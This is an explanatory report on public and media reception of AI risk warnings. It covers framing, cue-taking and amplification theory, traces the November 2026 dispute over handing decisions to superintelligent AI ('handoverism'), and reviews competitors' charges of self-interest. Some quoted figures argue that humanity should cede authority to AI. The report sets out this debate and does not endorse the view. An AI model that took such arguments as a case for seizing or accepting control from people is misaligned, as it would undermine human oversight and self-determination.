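# How the public and the media receive warnings about AI risk

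## Who warns about AI, who answers, and what polarisation means

An AI risk warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence may cause serious harm. Some warnings concern immediate harms, such as lost jobs, false information, bias and harm to children. Others concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Scientists, campaigners, politicians and the heads of AI companies all give such warnings. Most people encounter them second-hand, through a headline, a podcast clip or a rival's reply. Researchers in communication and political science study how these warnings reach the public. Most study the United States, so their results may not apply to countries with other parties and media.

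Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably, so two people who disagree about existential risk may have different outcomes in mind.

The heads of AI companies say openly that their product could go catastrophically wrong, which is unusual in disputes over dangerous products. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades denying that cigarettes cause cancer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Listeners may find a company head's warning more believable because it seems to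 go against the company's interest, or they may hear it as advertising for a powerful technology, as Serazio (2026) does in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*.

The people who respond to the warnings also come from varied backgrounds. Swoboda and colleagues list several who have argued in the press that talk of extinction distracts from present problems, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, and Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta. Competing firms and government officials also respond, often with interests of their own.

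### The letter and the statement of 2023

Scientists had warned about AI long before the public had much to do with it. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Newspapers took little notice. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a press database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found about 200 in British newspapers between 2007 and June 2023, or roughly one a month. The search would have missed articles that spoke only of "extinction" or "doom". By her account, interest grew from around 2017 and rose sharply in 2023.

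Two documents were central to the public warnings about AI. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed early on, and the number of signatures later reached 31,810. The letter presented immediate and existential harms together, beginning with propaganda and the automation of jobs and moving on to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

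The second document was a single sentence of 22 words, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. No leader from Meta signed. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 names on the day of its release.

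The sentence was deliberately short. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The brevity made the sentence easy to sign and print, but it also left reporters and opponents free to supply their own accounts of how the threat would arise and what to do about it.

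By autumn 2026, many warnings about AI risk were coming from inside the laboratories. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, passed 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024 received 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

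### Framing

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, which affects how people weigh the issue. The political scientist Robert Entman's widely quoted 1993 definition adds that communicators make some parts of reality more salient in order to promote a certain view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to AI using two frames. The "social progress" frame, which presents a technology as a way to solve problems and improve life, appeared in 55% of items in American coverage between March and October 2020. The "Pandora's box" frame, which presents a technology as something that may run out of control, appeared in 33%. The team then asked a nationally representative panel to describe AI in their own words. People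 who followed technology news were more likely to bring up each frame. Across the panel, the frame people brought up predicted their attitude to AI.

A survey like this cannot show whether the news taught people the frame or whether people who already thought that way sought out the news. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers provides better evidence on whether framing affects opinion. Participants who read a social progress text supported AI more than those who read a Pandora's box text, and support was lowest among those who saw the Pandora's box text beside a menacing image, such as the Terminator films' Skynet. Illustrating a story about AI risk with a red-eyed robot therefore probably influences readers' views of AI.

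The same frame can support different positions. Brewer and colleagues give the example of "public accountability", which one newspaper article used to argue for funding AI research for national security and another used to argue for banning official use of facial recognition. Probabilities can also be understood in different ways. Axios writes that a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. People outside hear a safety alarm, because they compare the number with the risk from an aircraft or a drug, where nobody would accept it.

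### Cue-taking

Few people can judge for themselves whether an AI system might escape control. The columnist in Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) admits that journalists cannot either, given that the specialists disagree. People can instead form an opinion from a cue, which is a sign of where a person or party they trust or distrust stands. For a cue to work, a voter has to hear it, recognise which side the speaker is on, and then move towards an ally's position or away from an opponent's. The voter may give little weight to the argument itself.

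Supporters' opinions should move together when the leaders of both parties agree, and divide when the leaders disagree. The division should appear first among people who follow politics closely, because they are the ones who hear the leaders' positions.

Politicians gave voters mixed cues about AI in September 2026. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Donald Trump, asked whether he had concerns about AI, answered, "I don't have any." A Republican voter could follow either Cruz or Trump, so the theory of cue-taking gives no reason to expect a clean division between the parties.

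Politicians also follow voters, which is a difficulty for the theory and matters for everything measured later. Lichtenberg points out that local opposition to data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, had hardened months before Cruz and Sanders spoke. A senator who sounds alarmed after public opinion has soured may be responding to voters as much as influencing them.

### Social amplification of risk

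The third idea concerns the route a message takes. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, wanted to know why some hazards that experts rate as minor cause great public concern, while others that kill many people cause little. Borrowing from communications engineering, they treat information about a risk as a signal that passes through "stations": the scientist who makes the assessment, the news media, activist groups, public agencies, opinion leaders and friends. Each station filters the signal, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a stronger or weaker version. People then act on what reaches them, and their actions have further effects. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, the nuclear industry faced stricter rules and greater opposition worldwide, although Kasperson and colleagues thought it unlikely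 that anyone would die of the radiation. Their examples of risks whose signals were weakened include smoking and indoor radon.

People judge a warning partly by its source. Kasperson and colleagues expected a message from an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates to pass easily through the people and institutions that relay it, and a press release from the nuclear industry to meet doubt. People are also more likely to believe a message that several different sources repeat. This scheme is hard to apply to AI, because Nobel laureates and the industry are giving much the same warning.

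Coxon's resignation shows how a warning spreads and loses detail as others repeat it. He posted on a Tuesday. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), endorsed the claim that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, in a post that drew 40 million views. By Wednesday night Coxon was on CNN and Hinton was on the BBC, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), and the singer Sheryl Crow was urging her Instagram followers to take him seriously, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hubinger had written that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best" but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios and Lichtenberg both reported the lack of a plan but omitted his belief that the company was trying.

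Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that Coxon's post spread when earlier warnings had stalled because a year of AI incidents and breakthroughs had made people more receptive. Lichtenberg adds another mechanism, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. True and false warnings can spread equally easily this way, so the number of views the post received is not evidence about AI. That number may also exceed the number of people who saw the post, since one person can view it several times.

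The framework has a weakness, which an essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, sums up in the question of whether a risk is "louder or riskier". Saying that the media amplified a risk suggests that they departed from some correct level. Yet Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is a "true" risk apart from the social one, and they offered only a "fledgling" framework. Because experts' estimates of AI risk differ widely, the framework is poorly suited to deciding whether the public is too frightened, though it is useful for tracing how a message spreads.

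### What the three ideas predict

Applied to a warning about AI, they lead to different expectations.

| What happens to the warning | Framing | Cue-taking | Social amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor cuts it to a clip | Viewers weigh AI by the aspect the editor kept | Little changes, unless the cut hides or reveals whose side the speaker is on | The signal spreads further and loses its qualifications |
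| A rival attacks it | Attention moves from the danger to the speaker's motives, if that frame becomes the louder one | People who trust the rival discount the warning; people who distrust the rival may credit it more | The quarrel brings more coverage, and more doubt about the source |
| One party adopts it | The effect depends on whether the party talks of jobs, children or extinction | A party gap opens | Friendly media strengthen the signal and hostile media weaken it |

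Researchers can test framing and cue-taking separately. If two groups read the same words attributed to different people, any difference in their answers comes from the messenger. If the name stays the same and the wording changes, any difference comes from the frame. Amplification is harder to disprove, because it is consistent with a rival's attack either spreading a warning or burying it.

### Three things people call polarisation

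Issue polarisation means that people's positions on an issue move apart into opposed camps. Affective polarisation is dislike of the people on the other side, whatever their positions. Partisan sorting means that people's opinions line up more closely with their party, without becoming more extreme. This can happen because people adopt their party's view or because they switch to a party that shares theirs.

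The invented figures below describe a country with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. A pollster asks people in both parties whether they want more rules on AI. The party gap is the difference in percentage points between the two parties. "Extreme" answers are a total ban on AI or no rules at all. Warmth is the average rating, from 0 to 100, that people give the other party's supporters.

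| | Democrats for more rules | Republicans for more rules | Party gap | Extreme answers, both parties | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 0 | 10% | 50 |
| After sorting only | 80% | 20% | 60 | 10% | 50 |
| After issue polarisation only | 50% | 50% | 0 | 70% | 50 |
| After affective polarisation only | 50% | 50% | 0 | 10% | 20 |

In the sorted country, the party gap has grown from zero to 60 points, but half the population still wants more rules and hardly anyone holds an extreme view. In the country with issue polarisation, most people have moved to one extreme or the other, but the party gap has not changed. A real country can undergo all of these changes at once. A wide party gap on AI is therefore a reason to check how extreme the answers are and how they have changed over time. The issue's salience, or how much people care about it, also matters, because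 a gap on an issue that people rank far below prices or health care may decide few votes.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A case report, such as Zeteo's account of the days after Coxon's post, can establish who said what and in which order, but not how typical the episode was or whether it changed anyone's mind. Content analysis, the systematic counting of themes in a body of texts, can show what is typical. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) finds existential risks in 6.7% of the North American news coverage of AI risk that it sampled, a smaller share than a viral week might suggest. That figure measures only what outlets published, and *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) acknowledges that counts of frames cannot establish causes. Polls measure the audience's own views. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Seismic Foundation,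 a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI. One such poll shows opinion on a single date and repeated polls show a trend, but neither can show which message produced it. For that, researchers use survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different texts. Work at the University of Zurich used this method to test whether talk of distant catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms. A difference between the groups is then an effect of the text, but usually of one short text, on people who answer minutes later and have not yet heard a rival's reply or discussed it with anyone.

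## One dispute traced: the November 2026 row over "surrendering free will" to AI

On 25 November 2026, Axios published an article headlined "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". It reported that people inside Anthropic commonly think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. The same day, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted anyone to surrender free will. By 27 November, outlets from Singapore to Canada had carried his denial.

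The article drew on interviews and an essay that are publicly available, so readers can compare its quotations with the original passages. The comparison shows, step by step, how a claim changes as people repeat it. One case cannot show how often this happens or whether the row changed public opinion.

This dispute was about whether people would voluntarily give up control to AI, whereas most warnings about a permanent loss of human control describe AI taking it against people's wishes.

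### What Axios reported

The opening sentence of Madison Mills's *Scoop* (2026) was narrower than the headline. Mills wrote that executives objected to "a common view inside Anthropic" that people should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Free will came up only in the next sentence, where unnamed critics feared a "slippery slope" towards forfeiting it. The headline thus presented the critics' prediction of where the view would lead as the view itself. For links shared on social media, Axios used another title, in which rivals opposed an "Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency to AI". That title attributed the opinion of some employees to the company as a whole.

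Mills relied on "people familiar with internal discussions" for her account of the opinion itself. They told her that a consensus had developed "among some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She did not say how many employees held this view or how many people had described it to her. Her sentence also combines the belief that a handover will happen with the belief that it often should, though someone may expect a handover and dread it.

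Other writers had already encountered both beliefs among AI developers. Two weeks earlier, Teslo (2026) had described in *Handing over humanity* a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared it less than everyone dying. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks before, found that many people there considered this one of the better outcomes. The idea soon had a name, "handoverism", which the venture capitalist Bill Gurley introduced to a larger audience on 16 November, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Mills's report that such views exist inside Anthropic is therefore easy to believe, though the link to one company and its chief executive was new.

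Mills also cited a "product vision slide", revealed in a lawsuit, that described the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She dated the slide to "several years ago" and linked to a post on X, but did not say who wrote it or name the case. Readers cannot tell from this whether the slide was company policy, one person's draft or a joke. Axios still used the phrase in the article's one-line summary, which said humans might now "willingly step aside" for such a utopia.

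According to Mills, Amodei and others argue that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps unethical, to withhold control from it. Supporters of this argument point to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less when statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The argument is strongest where everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, as they do about road deaths, and much weaker for government, where much of the disagreement is about which results to aim for.

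### Amodei's remarks in context

Mills supported her account of Amodei's thinking with four excerpts. She introduced them as areas where he believes "the best choice will be for humans to step back", but added in the same sentence that he had also spoken of "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if that means worse decisions. She did not give a source for this important qualification.

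The excerpt that best supports her comes from an interview with The New York Times in February 2026. Amodei said he wanted to hand decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and Mills noted his view that society would need time to adapt. He repeated much of this in November, when he wrote that letting AI do things like drive a car would save many lives. Such cases could include medicine and air traffic as well as driving, but the words Mills printed limit them to those where lives or safety are at stake. The excerpt is fair evidence that he would hand over some decisions, but it doesn't mention government.

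On defence, Mills quoted Amodei as saying that fully autonomous weapons might one day be "needed for the defense of democracy", if an adversary had them first. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, also from February, includes both the phrase and the condition. Mills did not mention that Amodei was explaining why Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that fire without any human involvement. Hours before the interview, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors from doing business with it. Straight after the words that Mills quoted, Amodei said, "But we have some concerns about them." He added that current systems were nowhere near reliable enough, and that nobody had yet worked out how to oversee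 an army of drones with no soldiers deciding whom to shoot. Later he described it as a fundamental principle that military officers have the right to decide questions of war for themselves and "not turn it over completely to a machine".

The concession was deliberate, however. Amodei told CBS that his company was "not categorically against" such weapons and had offered to help develop prototypes. In a statement the same month, Anthropic wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", before discussing the shortcomings of present systems. Mills accurately reported what both had said. But she listed weapons among the areas where he thinks people should step back, although he had spent the interview defending his refusal to let them do so yet. CBS had presented the interview in February as evidence that Amodei insisted on human control of weapons, under the headline *Anthropic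 CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines" despite clash with Pentagon*. Nine months later, Mills used it as evidence that he would give up that control.

Under the label "Education", Mills quoted a podcast from November 2024 in which Amodei predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he was talking about biology laboratories. Fridman, the host, had asked what a typical day would look like for a biologist working with very capable AI. Amodei said the AI would at first be like a graduate student who reads the literature, orders equipment, runs experiments and writes up the results, while a professor checks in occasionally. One professor might have a thousand such students. "At some point it'll flip around", he said, and the AI systems would become the principal investigators,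 the scientists who run a laboratory. He added, "So I think that's how it'll work on the research side". Shortly afterwards he remarked that "AI is not God" and said that the world would still need clinical trials and laws.

Mills mentioned the professor and the graduate students, so an attentive reader could tell that the subject was research. She did turn a prediction into a recommendation, but the distortion is modest because Amodei clearly welcomed the prospect. A few minutes earlier, he had called the future of AI-driven biology "beautiful".

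The news agency AFP cut the remark further. Its report, which ran in The Straits Times as *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), said only that Amodei had predicted, in late 2024, a time when AI systems would lead and would "be ordering humans or other AI systems around". AFP correctly called this a prediction, but it left out the laboratory context and put the sentence just below a denial about free will, so it reads as a forecast that machines will command humanity. This is the least fair use of Amodei's words in the dispute. AFP also repeated his remark about life-critical cases but left out the need for time to adapt and the many cases in which people should stay in charge.

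Amodei had expected this kind of treatment. Nine minutes before the remark about laboratories, Fridman asked him when powerful AI would arrive. Amodei replied that he was not at all confident, and that whoever clipped the interview would "crop out the thing I just said" and keep the date.

The last excerpt comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what might go right with AI. Mills described "one possible future economy" in which AI systems share out resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", and she noted that this judgement could derive from human values. Her description is close to the original and conveyed that Amodei was speculating. He was asking how people would live if AI became so capable and cheap that most of them could no longer earn anything. He wrote that nobody had done a good job of imagining the answer, and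 he listed some candidates: a large universal basic income, the AI-run economy that Mills quoted, an economy that runs on "Whuffie points" (a reputation currency from a science fiction novel), and the chance that human work stays valuable. He added that all of them have "tons of possible problems" and that some directions would be exploitative or dystopian.

In her summary near the top of the article, she wrote that Amodei had said AI "should oversee research and potentially distribute economic resources". In the podcast he had predicted what would happen in research, and in the essay he had listed having AI distribute resources as one option among several for the economy. The more careful version came later in the article, so readers who stopped after the opening saw only the stronger claim.

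Mills did not use another part of the essay that bears more directly on government. Amodei wrote, "I am not suggesting that we literally replace judges with AI systems", and proposed that AI might assist them. But he also imagined AI tools that monitor the police and the courts for violations of rights, and others that help citizens find common ground. Someone who fears a gradual handover could reasonably object to those proposals, which would have been better evidence for the article than a remark about laboratory work.

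### Rival executives and a governor

The critics whom Mills quoted had all spoken before her article appeared, and she acknowledged that none had named Anthropic. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". He was reflecting on superintelligence after Anthropic's breakthrough on a famous mathematics problem, so his post was at least indirectly connected to the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier in the month that he wanted "people to have the agency over the future". In another November remark, quoted by AFP, he called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer at the price of any say over what comes next.

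Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately annoyed by talk of handing decisions over to AI, because they feared it was feeding a public backlash against the technology. They were worried about how the idea sounds, so their annoyance is little evidence of how much control their own companies expect people to keep.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had made a longer argument that fits the article less well. In an October lecture at Harvard, he urged his audience to reject a "silent consensus" across the AI industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that the outcome is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI published a version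 of the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a week before the Axios article, with a note that the views were his own. He told Mills much the same, saying that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles and that "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Mills placed this after the remarks by Wang and Altman, as a name for what they were rebuking, which makes a criticism of fatalism across the whole industry look like one more attack on Anthropic.

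Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible Democratic candidate for president in 2028, gave a religious argument on Axios's own interview programme. Citing the Book of Genesis, he said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". This argument does not depend on what AI can do. If people's authority comes from God, making better decisions gives a machine no more right to it, and safety statistics for self-driving cars are irrelevant. Moore was also the only party politician quoted in the article, so his remark was the only one that voters could easily take as a sign of where a party stands.

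### Amodei's denial

Amodei replied in a long post on X that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek report, adds that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority could decide things more efficiently, speed would not justify the loss of self-determination. His reasoning resembles Moore's without the theology, since both hold that competence does not confer a right to rule.

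He thought the article had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from start to finish. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that letting AI govern society would be "a terrible idea". He called his view "mixed" on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would also accept limits on automation. Companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI so that people had time to adapt to job losses, and he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors fully autonomously.

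The distinction rebuts the headline but not the article's first sentence. Mills had reported a view that humanity should give up "some decision-making power", and a person who lets AI design drugs from end to end has given up some. Amodei chose to deny the most extreme version of the claim, which was also the easiest to deny. The distinction is also less clear than he made it sound, because setting a hospital's priorities or deciding who receives a benefit is both a task that software could complete and a part of governing.

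Amodei and Altman agreed on the central point. Castro reports that at a New York Times conference that month, Altman had rejected a gradual handover of society's future to AI as a "terrible idea", the same phrase Amodei used. Castro concluded that the executives may be less divided in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei made a similar point more sharply. He wrote that some AI chief executives, whom he did not name, were engaged in "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without doing anything different in their products. According to Constantin, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei against the slogans, so Anthropic's competitors were not all on the other side of the dispute.

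Amodei also had commercial reasons to reply. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market six days earlier, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, pointed out that on the day of his post the shares fell below their price on the first day of trading. This does not make his denial false, but a reader who discounts the rivals' statements as marketing should discount his equally.

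AFP observed that Amodei "did not address his previous remarks on the topic", while Castro reported that Amodei had pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he called for democratic oversight. Both accounts can be true if he cited his record in general but did not address the sentences Axios had quoted. He would have had good answers about the podcast and the weapons interview. The remark about life-critical cases would have been harder to answer, because in it he had said openly that he wanted to hand decisions over.

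Axios stood by the article. A spokesperson told Newsweek that it "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length. The version Axios published that morning included one sentence of response, in which an Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills did more to balance the article by mentioning the cases where he wants people to stay in charge.

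### One reply, several headlines

Editors presented Amodei's denial in quite different ways. Axios wrote that he "pushes back on Axios reporting", and The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, wrote that he "hits back at Axios and rival CEOs". Both headlines describe a quarrel without giving his position. Newsweek used the verb "warns", which presented his denial of an accusation as a warning about AI risk.

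Editors changed the apparent meaning of the AFP report by changing only its headline. The Straits Times accurately reported in its headline that Amodei denied wanting humans to "surrender" free will. A shorter title for the same page, in which he "denies surrendering free will to AI", reads as though someone had accused him of giving up his own. BNN Bloomberg ran the same report as *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' to AI* (2026), which leaves out "free will" and makes the surrender sound like defeat in a war.

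The Lebanese news site Ya Libnan reposted a later version of Axios's second article as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). Readers could not tell from the headline that anyone had attributed the notion to Amodei, although the article included his complaint that no careful reader of his work could have done so.

None of these headlines used the phrase "some decision-making power" from the first sentence of the original report. They all repeated "surrender" or "free will", except Newsweek's. Amodei himself had helped establish that wording when he quoted it to reject it.

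### The argument after the denial

By early December the argument had moved from what Amodei had said to what his company is doing. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The essay and transcripts quoted above support only part of that inference. In them, Amodei expects AI to take over a great deal of work and mostly welcomes it, but he is more cautious about courts and weapons.

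Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies and their leaders know that the public does not want a handover and that it is not a good solution. They have no better plan for a world with superintelligence, he argued, so they talk vaguely about doing something democratic. This criticism does not depend on any quotation. Every alternative he knew of was at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI. Amodei had accused his rivals of hiding behind slogans, and Mowshowitz extended the charge to most of the industry.

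AFP had found some evidence on this question in Anthropic's stock market listing documents. The company told investors that each new version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", and that in September Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on AI that improves itself, but did not say where they should be set.

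## Criticism of the warnings by competitors, officials and academics

In November 2026, Amodei accused rival executives of commercial positioning, a charge he had faced himself for three years. Critics of AI risk warnings argue that the warnings serve the companies that issue them, that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms, and that people who believed the warnings would stop building AI. These arguments concern the people who give the warnings or the effects of giving them, so someone could accept all of them and still think the danger is real.

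### The charge of self-interest

In October 2023, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was accusing them of trying to bend regulation to their companies' advantage. LeCun has also dismissed the danger itself, calling such fears "preposterously ridiculous" in a BBC interview in June 2023 and "complete B.S." in The Wall Street Journal in October 2024. Meta had a stake in the matter because it was then releasing its models for anyone to download and modify, which strict safety rules could have restricted.

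Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, objected to Amodei's May 2025 forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. At a conference in Paris in June, Huang said, "I pretty much disagree with almost everything he says". He added that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. On a podcast that summer, Amodei replied that he had never said anything of the kind and called Huang's claim an outrageous lie.

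David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025. He was responding on X to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, which argued that some fear of AI was appropriate. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Clark answered that working with startups had changed the company's views on regulation, and that Anthropic saw the importance of a single federal standard. A week later Amodei pointed out that the Californian safety law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Lawfare also notes that he often says rules should exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

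A year later Sacks made a more specific complaint, about a bill circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic had written it. The draft would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected it to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Computing power gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would cover smaller firms over time unless lawmakers raised it. This argument is better than the one about fear-mongering because anyone can check it against the bill's text.

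On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) summarises the essay's proposals as outside evaluators at every leading laboratory, common rules for AI companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both responded favourably. Three days earlier, however, Musk had written that Coxon's resignation "seems like a setup", and he went on to call it a "psyop", or psychological operation, according to *Who Is Manufacturing Our AI Anxiety* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

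Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down but ask for nothing in return. He wanted product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, rather than government approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

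The companies may have wanted legal cover in return. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so a joint slowdown could be illegal. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused them of using this as a pretext to "form a cartel". In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argued that "capture" was the wrong word because industry has no need to capture rules that big business created.

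Other critics see the warnings as advertising. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) cites the columnist Brian Merchant's idea of doom marketing, in which executives exaggerate their products' power to do good and harm in order to attract investors and impress customers. Huxiu gives the example of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched with a warning that frontier AI had crossed a dangerous threshold, while offering access to twelve organisations, including Apple, at $125 per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model produces). The contrast is awkward for Anthropic, but a company that sincerely thought a model dangerous might also restrict access and charge for it.

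The critics disagree about what the warnings are supposed to achieve. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 said that talk of all-powerful AI "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Sacks says the same talk is a way to get regulation. Karpf reconciles the two views by suggesting that the companies want rules like those they already follow instead of stricter ones.

### What a motive does to credibility

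A warning is weaker evidence when the person giving it has a motive to warn, and a hypothetical example shows how much weaker. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, so a listener who knows nothing else puts the chance of danger at 10%. An adviser with nothing to gain gives warnings for 80 of the dangerous technologies and, by mistake, for 180 of the 900 safe ones. When this adviser warns, the chance that the technology is dangerous is 80 in 260, or about 31%.

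If the adviser profits from warnings and issues them for 80% of technologies, whether dangerous or not, 80 warnings will be correct and 720 false. The chance of danger after a warning is then 80 in 800, or 10%, the same as before the warning. If the adviser has a weaker motive and warns about 40% of the safe technologies, the chance is about 18%.

So even a strong motive to warn only makes the warning uninformative. It gives the listener no reason to think the technology is safer than before, unless the adviser warns *more* often about safe technologies than dangerous ones. Many of the columns quoted above overlook this and conclude that the alarm is baseless because the companies have an interest in it. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from people who profit when the public is calm.

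### Testing the charge against the record

If executives had invented the danger to sell products or obtain favourable laws, their warnings should have begun when they had something to sell. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) shows that Amodei's began earlier. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a recorded debate about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Altman wrote in a blog post in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. This is strong evidence that their concern is older than their commercial interest in it. It does not rule out that the concern later became useful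 to them, or that they now express it in ways that suit their companies.

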